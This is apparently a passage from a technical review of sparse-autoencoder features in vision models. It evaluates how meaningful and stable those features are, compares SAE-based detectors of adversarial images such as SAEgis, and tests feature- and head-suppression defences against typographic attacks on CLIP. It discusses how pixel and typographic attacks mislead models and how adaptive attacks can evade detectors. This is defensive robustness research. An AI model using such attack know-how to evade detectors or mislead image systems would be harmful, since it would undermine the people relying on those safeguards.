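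In a stricter version, Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's weights at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. About 30% of the features still scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found something similar for SAEs trained on language models whose own weights were random. Text itself has a lot of structure, and a random detector can pick up some of it. Images also have plenty of structure, but these results don't show how often the same thing happens in vision.

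In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary features of DINOv2 with random directions. They looked for features that match a category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that includes the ImageNet classes. For each feature, they found the smallest category containing every class on which it fires, then calculated its coverage, the share of that category's classes that activate it. A feature that fires on every kind of whale and nothing else has a coverage of 1, while a feature that fires on three of the six classes in that smallest category has a coverage of 0.5.

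Of 491,520 SAE features across all layers, 479 (about 0.1%) had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the model's 61,440 original neurons. Sparsity alone may explain part of this difference, because a random direction without a threshold responds at least weakly to very many classes. A feature that fires on a single class also gets full coverage automatically. In layer 36, however, 90 features perfectly covered a category of several classes, such as whales, warships or woodwind instruments.

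Klotz gives the strongest evidence that training matters. The test uses human annotations of bird attributes in CUB and of objects in everyday scenes from COCO. For each attribute, an algorithm picks up to three dictionary features that together fire on the right photographs. The score on Klotz's edited image pairs, such as the same bird with a plain and a spotted breast, is

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

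where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in whether the matched features fire when an attribute appears, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average change when one disappears. If the features for "spotted" switch on in 40% of pairs, those for "plain" switch off in 30%, and none change in the wrong direction, the score is $0.4-(-0.3)=0.7$.

Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained SAEs and random activations, which scored near zero. So trained vision dictionaries contain features that follow visible attributes, even when the rest of the picture stays the same. But these features capture the attributes only partly, because classifiers trained on the annotations matched the attributes much better.

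Larger dictionaries were not always better. For TopK SAEs on birds, the match with the annotations improved up to 2,048 features, but the response to edited pictures peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. Some of the extra matches were probably coincidences, or came from features that respond to something that often accompanies the attribute. Klotz recommends dictionaries of moderate size. The largest dictionary tested had 4,096 features and was trained on one activation vector per image, so the best size may be different for SAEs trained on patches.

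### Dictionaries that change between training runs

Even a well-named feature may be missing from the next dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained SAEs four times on the same activations, changing only the random seed. To compare two dictionaries of $n$ features, they pair the features in whichever way gives the highest average similarity:

$$\text{stability}=\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i\cdot d'_{\pi(i)}.$$

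The directions have length 1, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them. Identical dictionaries score 1 even if their features are ordered differently. On DINOv2, TopK SAEs scored 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret this, as a first approximation, as half of the features reappearing and half being new. The average would be the same if every feature reappeared in a distorted form with a similarity of 0.54, so it can't distinguish the two cases. In one example, the second most important feature for "rabbit" in one run had a closest match of 0.58 in another.

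Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, builds every direction from real activations. A clustering algorithm first summarises the activations as 32,000 cluster centres, the rows of a matrix $C$. The dictionary is then

$$D = WC+\Lambda .$$

Each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that sum to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of cluster centres. $\Lambda$ is a correction of capped size that makes the dictionary flexible enough to reconstruct well. This relaxed version raised stability to 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, compared with 89.5% for the TopK SAE. An older method, convex non-negative matrix factorisation, was just as stable but explained only 55.5%.

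Some of the gain may come from how the dictionary is initialised. In the published pseudocode, $W$ starts as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ starts at zero, so the initial dictionary is the first few thousand cluster centres. If the four runs used the same centres, they also started from the same dictionary. A fairer comparison would give the ordinary SAEs a shared starting dictionary too.

Archetypal SAEs also did better at separating known objects. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and checked whether a single feature could detect each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right 94.5% of the time and the TopK SAE 81.4%. The TopK result is less impressive than it looks, because a feature that never fires would be right 80% of the time about an object that appears in a fifth of the collages.

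Stability between runs does not guarantee stability under attack. If a faint texture accompanies stripes in photographs, it affects the real activations. A direction built from those activations can include the texture, so every run could find the same brittle feature.

### Editing features and reusing them

Editing a feature can test its name more directly, by showing whether the model's output changes as expected from the name. When Stevens and colleagues lowered a "blue feathers" feature of CLIP in a photograph of a blue jay, a classifier's prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. They also suppressed a "sand" feature of DINOv2 in every patch of a picture. A model that labels each region then labelled the sand "earth, ground" or "water", and its labels for the rest of the picture stayed nearly the same.

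These predictions are specific enough that they would be unlikely to hold if the names were badly wrong. However, Stevens and colleagues found the features by hand in an interactive tool and give examples instead of success rates. Sharma's aircraft features, also picked by hand, never changed a prediction when set to zero. The size of the edit may explain some of the difference, because Stevens and colleagues' tool can also push a feature below zero. Changing an activation from 3 to −5, for example, subtracts 8 times the feature's direction, although the image had contributed only 3 times that direction.

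Olson and colleagues tested more names by editing features in the text encoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. A vision-language model named each feature by comparing images generated with and without the edit. They used CLIP to measure how well the edited images matched their prompts. Over 100 prompt-feature pairs, the average similarity was 0.216 for the original prompt and 0.228 when the prompt also contained the feature's name. The increase is consistent with the names being accurate, but they don't report how well the unedited images matched the longer prompt, so adding the name might have raised the similarity even without the edit.

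Dictionary features can also be useful when nobody has named them. Olson and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet, using either a model's original activations or its SAE features, and tested them on unusual images. With DINOv2, the SAE features raised accuracy from 58.2% to 61.8% on photographs chosen because they are hard to classify, and from 62.2% to 63.4% on sketches. On paintings, cartoons and other artistic renditions, they lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 66.3%. With a ResNet, the SAE features lowered accuracy on every test set.

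The abstract also describes the features as useful for detecting images unlike the training data. The experiments measure accuracy and reconstruction error on such images, but not detection rates. None of the images contained a pixel attack, so the gains are evidence about unusual content but not about brittleness.

### Why top-activating photographs can't reveal a brittle feature

The clean images that most strongly activate a "stripes" feature could all show stripes even if an attack can make the feature fire on a white wall. Looking at these images doesn't reveal the smallest change that would make the feature fire.

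Suppose this feature's value before its threshold is $s+t$, where $s$ responds to visible stripes and $t$ to a faint texture. Across ordinary photographs, $s$ has a standard deviation of 5 and $t$ one of 0.5, and the two are independent. The feature's correlation with stripes alone is then

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{5^2+0.5^2}}\approx0.995 .$$

Nearly all the top images show stripes, and a person can predict the feature's value from the stripes almost perfectly. But if an attack within the budget can raise the stripe value $s$ by 0.3 and the texture value $t$ by 6, it can move a white wall from 0 to 6.3, above a threshold of 5, and the feature fires. The texture is then 12 standard deviations from its usual value, so looking at a million more photographs would hardly help anyone discover its effect.

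The other tests have the same limitation. Klotz's test edits pictures in ways people can see. Stevens and colleagues change the activation inside the model, which tests how the feature affects the output but not which pixels can activate it. Han and colleagues trace an activation back to the parts of the image that caused it. When they added patches to a blank image in order of their influence on the feature, its activation recovered faster than when they started with the patches where it fired most. For example, a "roaring face" feature needed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth. This method helps people name a feature more accurately, but it still explains only its activation on an unaltered photograph.

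A low autointerpretability score isn't a sign that a feature is brittle either. Fel and colleagues found features of DINOv2 that respond to the shadows of dogs and to the edges of petals. Captions of square patches could easily miss such patterns, even if small attacks can't disturb the features.

The autointerpretability score could test brittleness if researchers ran a feature attack on the test images but kept the captions of the clean ones. The captions would still describe what a person sees, so the predicted activations would stay the same. Any fall in their correlation with the actual activations would show how much less well the feature's name predicts its activation under attack.

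## Detecting attacked images from dictionary features

Dictionary features can help detect attacked images even if nobody knows what the features respond to, because a detector only needs features whose activations differ between clean and attacked images. Several groups built such detectors in 2025 and 2026, and their results are some of the most direct evidence on how attacks change dictionary features. However, a feature that helps detect an attack is not necessarily one that the attack exploits.

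### How SAEgis works

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) introduces SAEgis, a detector for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about pictures. The researchers trained TopK SAEs at nine places in the model, each with 32,768 features and at most 64 active at once. They used 500,000 training samples from a public dataset, with no attacked images added.

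The tests covered three published attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack. In all three, the attacker alters an image using models whose gradients are available, such as CLIP, and relies on the change also misleading other models. M-Attack and FOA-Attack make the image's internal representation resemble that of a chosen target image, so that the victim model describes the target instead.

SAEgis needs some attacked images to decide which features to watch. The model processes an image as a set of tokens $T$, each covering a small region. If $a_{i,t}(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$ of image $x$, the feature's score is its peak activation times the logarithm of its spread:

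$$\text{score}_i(x)=\max_{t\in T} a_{i,t}(x)\cdot\log\big(1+|\{t\in T: a_{i,t}(x)>0\}|\big).$$

A feature that reaches 5 at a single token scores 3.5, and one that reaches 2 and fires at 300 tokens scores 11.4. Without the logarithm, the scores would be 5 and 600, so widespread features would outrank all the others.

The researchers averaged each feature's score over 100 attacked images and over 800 clean ones, and kept the 256 features whose average rose most under attack. For a new image, SAEgis counts how many of these features, the set $S$, fire at an average token:

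$$N(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{i\in S}\mathbf{1}\big(a_{i,t}(x)>0\big).$$

It raises an alarm if $N(x)$ exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that 2% of a separate set of 100 clean images triggered the alarm.

SAEgis detects a change in *which* features are active. It doesn't rely on an increase in the total number of active features, like the one PGD caused in the ResNet-18, because that total can't rise above 64 per token. If all features were active equally often, 256 random ones would give a count of $64\times256/32{,}768=0.5$.

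The count undoes much of the logarithm's intended effect. In an image with 400 tokens, a selected feature adds 1 to $N(x)$ if it fires at every token but 0.0025 if it fires at only one. The alarm therefore depends mostly on widespread features, which suits these three attacks because they alter the whole image. It may work much less well for an attack on one small region.

### New datasets and new attacks

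The researchers used two sets of everyday images (NIPS17 and LLaVA) and one of medical images. Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. They compared SAEgis with a dense baseline, which averages the model's original activations separately for clean and attacked images, then checks which average a new image's activations resemble more. The baseline draws on *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, in which Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) detected attacked images with a single direction in a model's activations.

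They also tested *PIP* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). This method prompts the model with an irrelevant question, such as whether the picture contains a clock, and trains a linear classifier on the model's attention to each part of the image.

In the table, precision is the share of alarms that were real attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that raised an alarm. The one-layer versions use the layer that passes image information to the language model, and the three-layer versions add two earlier vision layers.

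| Detector | Same dataset and attack, precision / recall | New dataset, precision / recall | New attack, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, one layer | 98.1 / 89.9 | 93.3 / 85.3 | 95.2 / 40.7 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 97.7 / 97.0 | 93.1 / 96.2 | 98.6 / 95.8 |
| Dense, one layer | 98.3 / 88.4 | 67.8 / 92.5 | 96.3 / 43.0 |
| Dense, three layers | 97.6 / 98.6 | 71.4 / 99.9 | 99.3 / 96.8 |
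| PIP | 97.8 / 92.4 | 96.8 / 70.4 | 97.6 / 83.2 |

With three layers, the dense baseline did about as well as SAEgis when the dataset stayed the same, even if the attack was new. The dictionary helped only when the researchers chose the features on one dataset and tested them on another.

Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images, so precision and recall together determine the number of false alarms. On new datasets, the three-layer dense baseline flagged about 48% of clean images on average and SAEgis about 8%. In the worst cases, the dense baseline flagged 96% and SAEgis 22%. SAEgis still raised about four times as many false alarms as intended.

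The threshold also came from the old dataset, which makes these results worse than they need to be. A hospital installing a detector could reset the threshold using its own clean scans. If all clean scans score higher than clean photographs, a new threshold would remove most false alarms and could help the dense baseline more than SAEgis. The researchers don't report such a test.

In all 27 combinations of dataset and attack, PIP's precision and recall imply exactly two false alarms per 100 clean images. A threshold set on other images would be very unlikely to give the same rate every time, especially on a new dataset. PIP's threshold most likely came from the clean test images themselves. If so, PIP had an advantage in precision over the other detectors, and its recall isn't comparable with theirs.

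The one-layer detectors can miss attacks that weren't used to choose their features. With features chosen on SSA-CWA images, one-layer SAEgis caught only 40.7% of images from the other two attacks. Using the first vision layer instead raised this to 90.5%.

The researchers chose the layers and the number of features by testing on one of the combinations they later report, so the averages may be slightly optimistic. They also don't say how many attacked images misled Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

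### How rare false alarms have to be

SAEgis states that its threshold ensures a false-alarm rate of at most 2%, but a set of 100 clean images can't ensure that. Even if the threshold were set at the highest of the 100 scores, the true false-alarm rate would exceed 2% if none of the images came from the highest-scoring 2% of all clean images, which has a probability of $0.98^{100}\approx13\%$. Getting this risk below 5% takes at least 149 images. SAEgis uses a lower threshold, which two of the 100 images exceed, so the chance that its true rate is above 2% is about 68%.

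In *VoteAlign*, Wan and Yang (2026) set the threshold of a detector for CLIP using the stricter rule behind this calculation and 50,000 clean images. They trained three small networks and a separate linear classifier on CLIP's original activations. The detector raises an alarm only if the networks' average score is high and the linear classifier agrees. At a perturbation budget of 3/255, it caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 clean images.

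The difference matters because most images that a deployed model receives are clean. Suppose one image in 1,000 is attacked. Among 100,000 images, a detector with 97% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate catches 97 of the 100 attacks but also flags 1,998 clean images, so fewer than 5% of its alarms are real. With Wan and Yang's rates, about 79% of alarms would be real. Zhang and colleagues measured the same effect with PIP. On attacks against the image encoder, a type of attack absent from its training data, PIP's precision fell from 90.9% with equal numbers of clean and attacked images to 50% with ten clean images for each attacked one.

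Wan and Yang's detector doesn't use a dictionary. It protects a different model from a different attack, and it was trained on that attack, so its results can't be compared directly with those of SAEgis. But they show that a detector can be very accurate on an attack it was trained on without using sparse features.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

SAEgis reports negligible differences in SAE reconstruction error between clean and attacked images, though it gives no numbers. The error therefore seems unlikely to work as a simple way to detect attacks, even though an SAE trained on ordinary images might be expected to reconstruct attacked ones badly. The earlier CLIP experiment supports this finding, because the attacks still worked after an SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations.

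*Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) explains why a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that an input is normal. Suppose an autoencoder has learned that its training data lie along a line, between −1 and 1. It can also perfectly reconstruct a point at 100 on that line, far outside the training data. An SAE has the same problem with every direction in its dictionary. If an attack raises an active feature from 3 to 30, the decoder can add ten times as much of that feature's direction. The error grows only if the attack moves the activations in a way that no combination of 64 features can match.

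Reconstruction error can help detect attacks in other settings. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) uses it together with the shift in the autoencoder's internal code. In that paper, the attacker generates misleading activations with a variational autoencoder, and these activations reconstruct less well than genuine ones.

The SAEgis result doesn't rule out a larger error for attacks that exploit quirks of a single network. SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack are designed to work on models the attacker can't inspect, so they should mostly exploit patterns that many models share.

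### What the attack-sensitive features respond to

SAEgis shows which selected features are shared across datasets and attacks, but it doesn't label any of the 256 features or publish the images that activate them.

A substantial share of the selected features were the same across all three datasets, including the medical one. Two sets of 256 features chosen at random would have only about two features in common. Some of the overlap may come from the score, which favors features with large activations everywhere, but the overlap makes it unlikely that the selection mostly picked up noise from a small sample.

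The features selected for the three attacks also overlapped heavily in the first vision layer. In deeper layers, SSA-CWA shared fewer and fewer features with the other two, and detection across attacks weakened too. With features chosen on SSA-CWA, recall for M-Attack on medical images was 83% in the first vision layer, 56% in the middle one and 30% in the layer before the language model. The researchers suggest that all the attacks leave similar fine textures in the image, which early layers pick up, whereas their effects on deeper layers depend on the method. This is plausible, because early layers mostly respond to textures and edges.

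The attack-sensitive features must also respond to something in ordinary images, or the SAE would not have learned them. Film grain, woven cloth and compression artefacts are possible examples. A failure of SAEgis supports this. With features chosen on LLaVA images attacked with SSA-CWA, the one-layer version flagged 41 of 100 clean medical images as attacked, which means that many clean scans contain something that activates these features.

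SAEgis shows that certain features become more active under attack, but not whether they predict the label on clean images. They could be the brittle features that Ilyas and colleagues described, which the model relies on, or they could respond to noise that has little effect on the model's output.

Random noise of the same size as the attack would help separate these explanations, but the SAEgis researchers didn't test it. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, ran a similar check on a model that controls a robot from camera images. The attack was a visible patch in the camera view. Several features of an SAE trained only on clean robot runs switched on and off with the patch. The alarm itself was a linear probe on the original activations, which caught 82–85% of attacked frames with a false-alarm rate below 1%. (They used the SAE to suppress a feature after an alarm.)

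In a separate test, the probe flagged 5.7% of frames with a white patch, 2.2% with a black patch and 100% with a patch of random noise. It had apparently learned to detect noisy patterns rather than attacks. A second probe, trained on a pasted picture of a robot gripper, flagged only 19.7% of the noise patches. If SAEgis also flags harmless noise, it could still be useful for detecting attacks, but we would learn little from its features about what makes the model vulnerable.

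Another possible explanation in deeper layers is that some selected features represent what is in the target images, since M-Attack and FOA-Attack push an image towards a target. If the targets for the medical scans were everyday photographs (the paper doesn't say), attacked scans would activate features for everyday photographs. This would help explain why the dense baseline, after learning from medical images, flagged almost every clean LLaVA image as an attack. Such features could be accurately named concepts that the attack has activated, rather than brittle textures.

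Recall was stable only with at least 128 features, which the researchers take as a sign that attacks activate many features jointly. Attacks that work through interference should do this. But a single faint texture would have the same effect if the SAE had split it into many features. The researchers also varied the number of features in only one layer, with one attack and one pair of datasets.

### Detectors that look at the concepts

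*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trained a small network on CLIP's SAE features to sort images into four groups: those CLIP classified correctly, ordinary mistakes, mistakes caused by corruption such as blur, and mistakes caused by attacks. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 73.0%, compared with 63.5% for a network trained on CLIP's original activations. Part of the gain came from retraining the SAE on examples of these failures. Without this retraining, accuracy was 66.5%.

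Ma and colleagues then took the 1,000 features that were active most often in each group. They called a feature class-specific if its top images came from few classes, and ambiguous if they came from many.

| Images | Ambiguous features | Class-specific features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 297 | 703 |
| Ordinary mistakes | 414 | 586 |
| Mistakes after corruption | 384 | 616 |
| Mistakes after attacks | 373 | 627 |

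Attacked images activated more ambiguous features and fewer class-specific ones than correctly classified images did. The shift was even larger for images that CLIP misclassified without an attack, so most of it seems to accompany errors in general and may not mean that attacks replace evidence about the object with styles and textures. Images misclassified without an attack are often unclear to begin with, and comparing each attacked image with its own clean version would remove this difference. Ma and colleagues show pictures of individual features that appear or disappear during failures, but the examples are corrupted images, not attacked ones.

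*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to name each feature from the images that activate it most. Its detector compares an image's active features with the average for the image's predicted class, and flags images that differ too much. Blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted photographs stood out most in early and middle layers, as attacked images did for SAEgis. The names of the most active features also fitted unusual images less well than ordinary ones.

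Karmacharya and colleagues didn't test attacked images, but their method would suit the SAEgis features. It could show whether the features' names describe textures, such as grain, or objects that aren't in the picture. Their results also give reason to test SAEgis on corrupted images, since early-layer features that react to attacks may also react to image flaws from a bad camera.

Ding and colleagues' method scores concepts chosen in advance and uses the entropy of those scores to flag attacked images. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Against FGSM, the AUC ranged from 0.869 to 0.974, compared with 0.828 to 0.901 for the best of six older methods on the same tests.

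The result for the ResNet on ImageNet is hard to explain. The detector reached an AUC of 0.869, even though the average entropy at the layer it used was 0.185 on clean images and 0.186 on attacked ones. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, that standard deviation would have to be about 0.0006. The same calculation for the ViT on CelebA gives about 0.057. Ding and colleagues don't show the distributions, so it isn't clear what the detector picked up in the ResNet.

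### Attackers who know about the detector

The attacks in the SAEgis tests aimed only to mislead the model, and none was adaptive, meaning designed with knowledge of the detector. This is a serious gap because adaptive attacks defeated ten proposed detection methods and, later, thirteen other defences, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. Wan and Yang also tested only attacks on the classifier. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) did test adaptive attacks in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, but their detector relies on how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general text prompts and does not use an SAE.

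There is also a theoretical reason for doubt. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to attacks of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier robust to attacks of size $\epsilon/2$. Suppose an attacker has moved a clean image by at most $\epsilon/2$. The classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked image for one that the detector accepts, and gives that image's label. The search can succeed because the clean image is within that distance. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the clean image, so a robust detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

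The search would take far too long in practice, but the proof is a useful check on detection results. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claimed results for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed.

SAEgis would probably be in the same position if its results held against adaptive attacks. The paper doesn't state the perturbation budget, but M-Attack's default in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) is 16, presumably out of 255. For a classification task, a detector with over 90% recall and few false alarms at that budget would imply a classifier with roughly 90% accuracy under attack at 8/255. The best CIFAR-10 model listed in *Auto-ART* reaches 70.69% at 8/255. So SAEgis's recall would very likely fall under adaptive attacks, though nobody has measured how far. 16/255 is also twice the usual budget,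 and smaller attacks may activate fewer of the selected features.

An adaptive test would also provide evidence about the features' role in the model's vulnerability. If attacks still worked without activating the 256 features, the activations that SAEgis detects would be a side effect of particular attack methods. If attacks consistently failed unless they activated these features, that would be much better evidence that the vulnerability depends on them.

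## Switching features off or holding them fixed as a defence

If an attack works through particular dictionary features, a defender could go beyond detecting it and switch those features off, so that the model answers without them. Researchers have tried this mostly against typographic attacks, which need no gradients. For example, if someone writes "tiger" across a photograph of something else, CLIP may classify the photograph as a tiger.

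### Suppressing CLIP's text features

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 49,152 features on CLIP's ViT-B/32 image encoder and looked for features that respond to text. They wrote a misleading word on a copy of every image in ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. They then selected each feature $j$ whose average activation was clearly higher on the copies:

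$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{with text}}[z_j] > \mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}[z_j]+\tau, \qquad \tau=1.$$

To catch text features that this rule missed, Joseph and colleagues added every feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one. Random directions in CLIP's 768 dimensions are almost never that similar, so the added features should be related to the selected ones. The final set had 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary. The researchers set them all to zero at the last layer and measured accuracy on three sets of typographic attacks.

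They compared the result with Defense-Prefix, an earlier method by Azuma and Matsui that learns an extra token to go before the class name in CLIP's text encoder.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues' images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| SAE features suppressed | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Suppressing the features lowered accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 0.7 percentage points. The two defences combine easily, because one changes only the text encoder and the other only the image encoder. The SAE's lead over Defense-Prefix on PAINT is weak evidence that it works better, since PAINT has just 110 images and a difference of 0.01 is about one image.

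The selection rule favours features for text in general over features for the meaning of a particular word. Suppose a "tiger" feature rises by 20 whenever the word "tiger" appears. If the added words are drawn evenly from 100 class names, the feature's average rises by only 0.2, too little for the rule to select it. By the last layer, CLIP may already have turned the written word into evidence for tigers, which could be one reason the defence recovers only part of the lost accuracy. Joseph and colleagues studied only the last layer for these attacks, so it isn't clear whether suppressing text features in earlier layers would work better.

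They used a similar method on cues that are misleading without any attack. To make CLIP rely less on hair colour when classifying celebrities by gender, they suppressed features for blond hair. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose from 77.78% to 81.11% at the best layers. The percentages fit a group of 180 photographs, so six more were classified correctly. Suppressing background features when CLIP classified birds as waterbirds or landbirds raised the worst group's accuracy from 22.43% to 24.61%. A looser rule, which accepted losses of up to 4% in other groups, raised the worst group's accuracy to 86.67% for the celebrities and 36.6% for the birds. Suppressing the model's original neurons helped less. It raised the worst group's accuracy to at most 78.89% for the celebrities and left it unchanged for the birds, which suggests that the dictionary separates these cues better than the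 neurons do.

### Finding the attention heads that carry text

Researchers can also find where CLIP processes written text without a dictionary, by examining its attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. CLIP classifies an image from its class token, so a written word can affect the answer only if some heads carry information about it to that token.

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first trained linear probes to identify the added word from the class token. At the last layer, the probes were over 99% accurate for every CLIP model tested. Their accuracy was low in early layers and rose sharply in the second half of the network, while the accuracy of probes for the object in the picture rose gradually.

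To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues wrote text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention to the image that fell on the text. They went through the heads from the highest share to the lowest and switched off each one whose removal improved accuracy on attacked images. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement.

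This took 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most about 10% of the heads in any model. Accuracy on a typographic version of ImageNet-100 rose by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points, for example from 46.7% to 68.8% in ViT-G. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images changed by less than one point. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, the method raised accuracy on one set of attacked images from 62.1% to 81.4%.

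There is good evidence that these heads process text. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B was also more active on some ordinary photographs, many of which contained watermarks or copyright tags. Switching the heads off also made the models much worse at reading, so the defence is unsuitable for a model that has to read signs or labels. ViT-B's accuracy on a word-recognition test fell from 55.5% to 25.0%.

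Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which ran a text detector on each image and blurred whatever it found. On the typographic ImageNet-100, this beat switching off heads for all five model sizes, by 10.8 points in ViT-G, and hardly affected clean accuracy. However, it has to run on every image. *QuISE* (2026) also edits the image, replacing the misleading text with text unrelated to both the question and the picture, and needs no access to the model. The strength of such defences is a reason not to treat accuracy gains alone as a measure of how well a dictionary explains CLIP.

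### A transcoder and a test without a dictionary

*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) combines dictionary learning with the search for attention heads. It uses a sparse transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of a later step in the model instead of rebuilding its input. The transcoder has a separate encoder for each head, so every feature belongs to one head, and it uses these features to predict what the whole attention layer adds to the model's activations.

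Liu and colleagues used two scores to find heads that carry text. The first is the average CLIP similarity among the images that activate a feature most. A feature for Siamese cats fires on similar images, whereas a text feature may fire on product labels, book covers and watermarks that have only text in common. Heads with unusually low similarity are therefore likely to carry text. This score requires neither labels nor images with added words. The second score uses images with words added at known positions and measures how much of a feature's activation comes from the text.

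They then made the class token ignore the image patches in the selected heads. The table gives the average accuracy of five CLIP models. The edited ImageNet-100 images show words on neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and other realistic objects.

| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | Edited ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
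| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 71.4% |
| Transcoder, image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
| Transcoder, text attribution | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |

Image similarity lowered scores on clean images the most, by 3.3 points for the largest model. Suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong reduced the loss to 0.4 points.

On Materzyńska and colleagues' images, the transcoder reached 82.4% with image similarity, compared with 67.8% for Defense-Prefix and 63.7% for Dyslexify. The comparison isn't exact, because the percentages for individual models are consistent with a set of 160 images for the transcoder and 180 for the older methods. The undefended models averaged 45.6% on the smaller set and about 51% on the larger one, and the transcoder still has the largest gain over its baseline.

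The dictionary seems to contribute little to these gains. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from the same group, replaced the learned features with random directions in each head's output. It scored each head by measuring how much of the activation along each direction came from text and averaging the results. The defence reached 71.7% on RTA-100, 77.0% on the edited ImageNet-100 and 81.0% on clean images. These results are about as good as the transcoder's and required no training. If most of what a head outputs depends on text, almost any direction in its output will show this.

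The transcoder paper reports a similar result in its appendix, which compares several ways of ranking heads with the measured benefit of switching off each head alone. In ViT-B/16, a ranking based on gradients, with no dictionary, had a rank correlation of 0.65 with this benefit, compared with 0.57 for the transcoder's text attribution. A ranking by image similarity reached 0.71, but fell to 0.49 when an ordinary transcoder replaced the one with separate heads. So the dictionary is most useful when no pictures with added text are available.

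In their transcoder study, Liu and colleagues also tested whether the heads respond to words or just to letter shapes. Scrambled letters produced almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and a fairly similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). "Text" is therefore a fair name for what the heads detect, but "readable words" would be too narrow. In ViT-B/16, even a plain border around the image gave a useful ranking, so some of that model's text heads may respond to borders too.

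Switching off random heads was usually a poor defence, but not always. In ViT-H/14, switching off random sets of the same size raised accuracy on attacked images by 7.9 points on average. In the largest model, the best of 20 random sets raised it by 12.6 points, almost as much as the 12.8 points from the set chosen by image similarity. An improvement after switching off a component is therefore weak evidence about that component unless it is compared with the effect of switching off random ones. Joseph and colleagues give no such comparison for their typographic results.

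These defences also help less in models that answer questions about images. Liu and colleagues used random directions to raise average accuracy under attack by 0.01 to 1.73 points in seven such models, for example from 70.1% to 71.7% in Qwen3-VL-8B. These models pass all the image patches to a language model, so information about a word can reach the answer by many other routes.

### Why removing text is easier than removing a pixel attack

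Typographic attacks work because CLIP detects text reliably. The attacks in these benchmarks include handwritten sticky notes photographed beside everyday objects, and CLIP recognises the words despite differences in lighting, size and handwriting. Its text features can be named sensibly and respond to text that is in the picture. CLIP goes wrong by using the word as evidence about the object, much as the drake classifier used water as evidence for drakes.

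A defender who wants to switch off a model's text features knows in advance which concept to look for, and can find its features by adding text to ordinary images. The model can also still classify cats and dogs without these features, because that task rarely requires reading.

Neither advantage applies to an imperceptible attack. Suppose a small pixel change makes CLIP classify a cat as a deer. If the change activates CLIP's real deer features, switching them off would also stop the model from recognising deer. If the change works through interference, it may slightly alter hundreds of features, and switching off a few of them would not remove it. In the earlier experiment, passing CLIP's activations through an SAE restored the right label on at most 11% of attacked images. A next step would be to switch off the features that SAEgis uses to detect pixel attacks and test whether those attacks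 still succeed.

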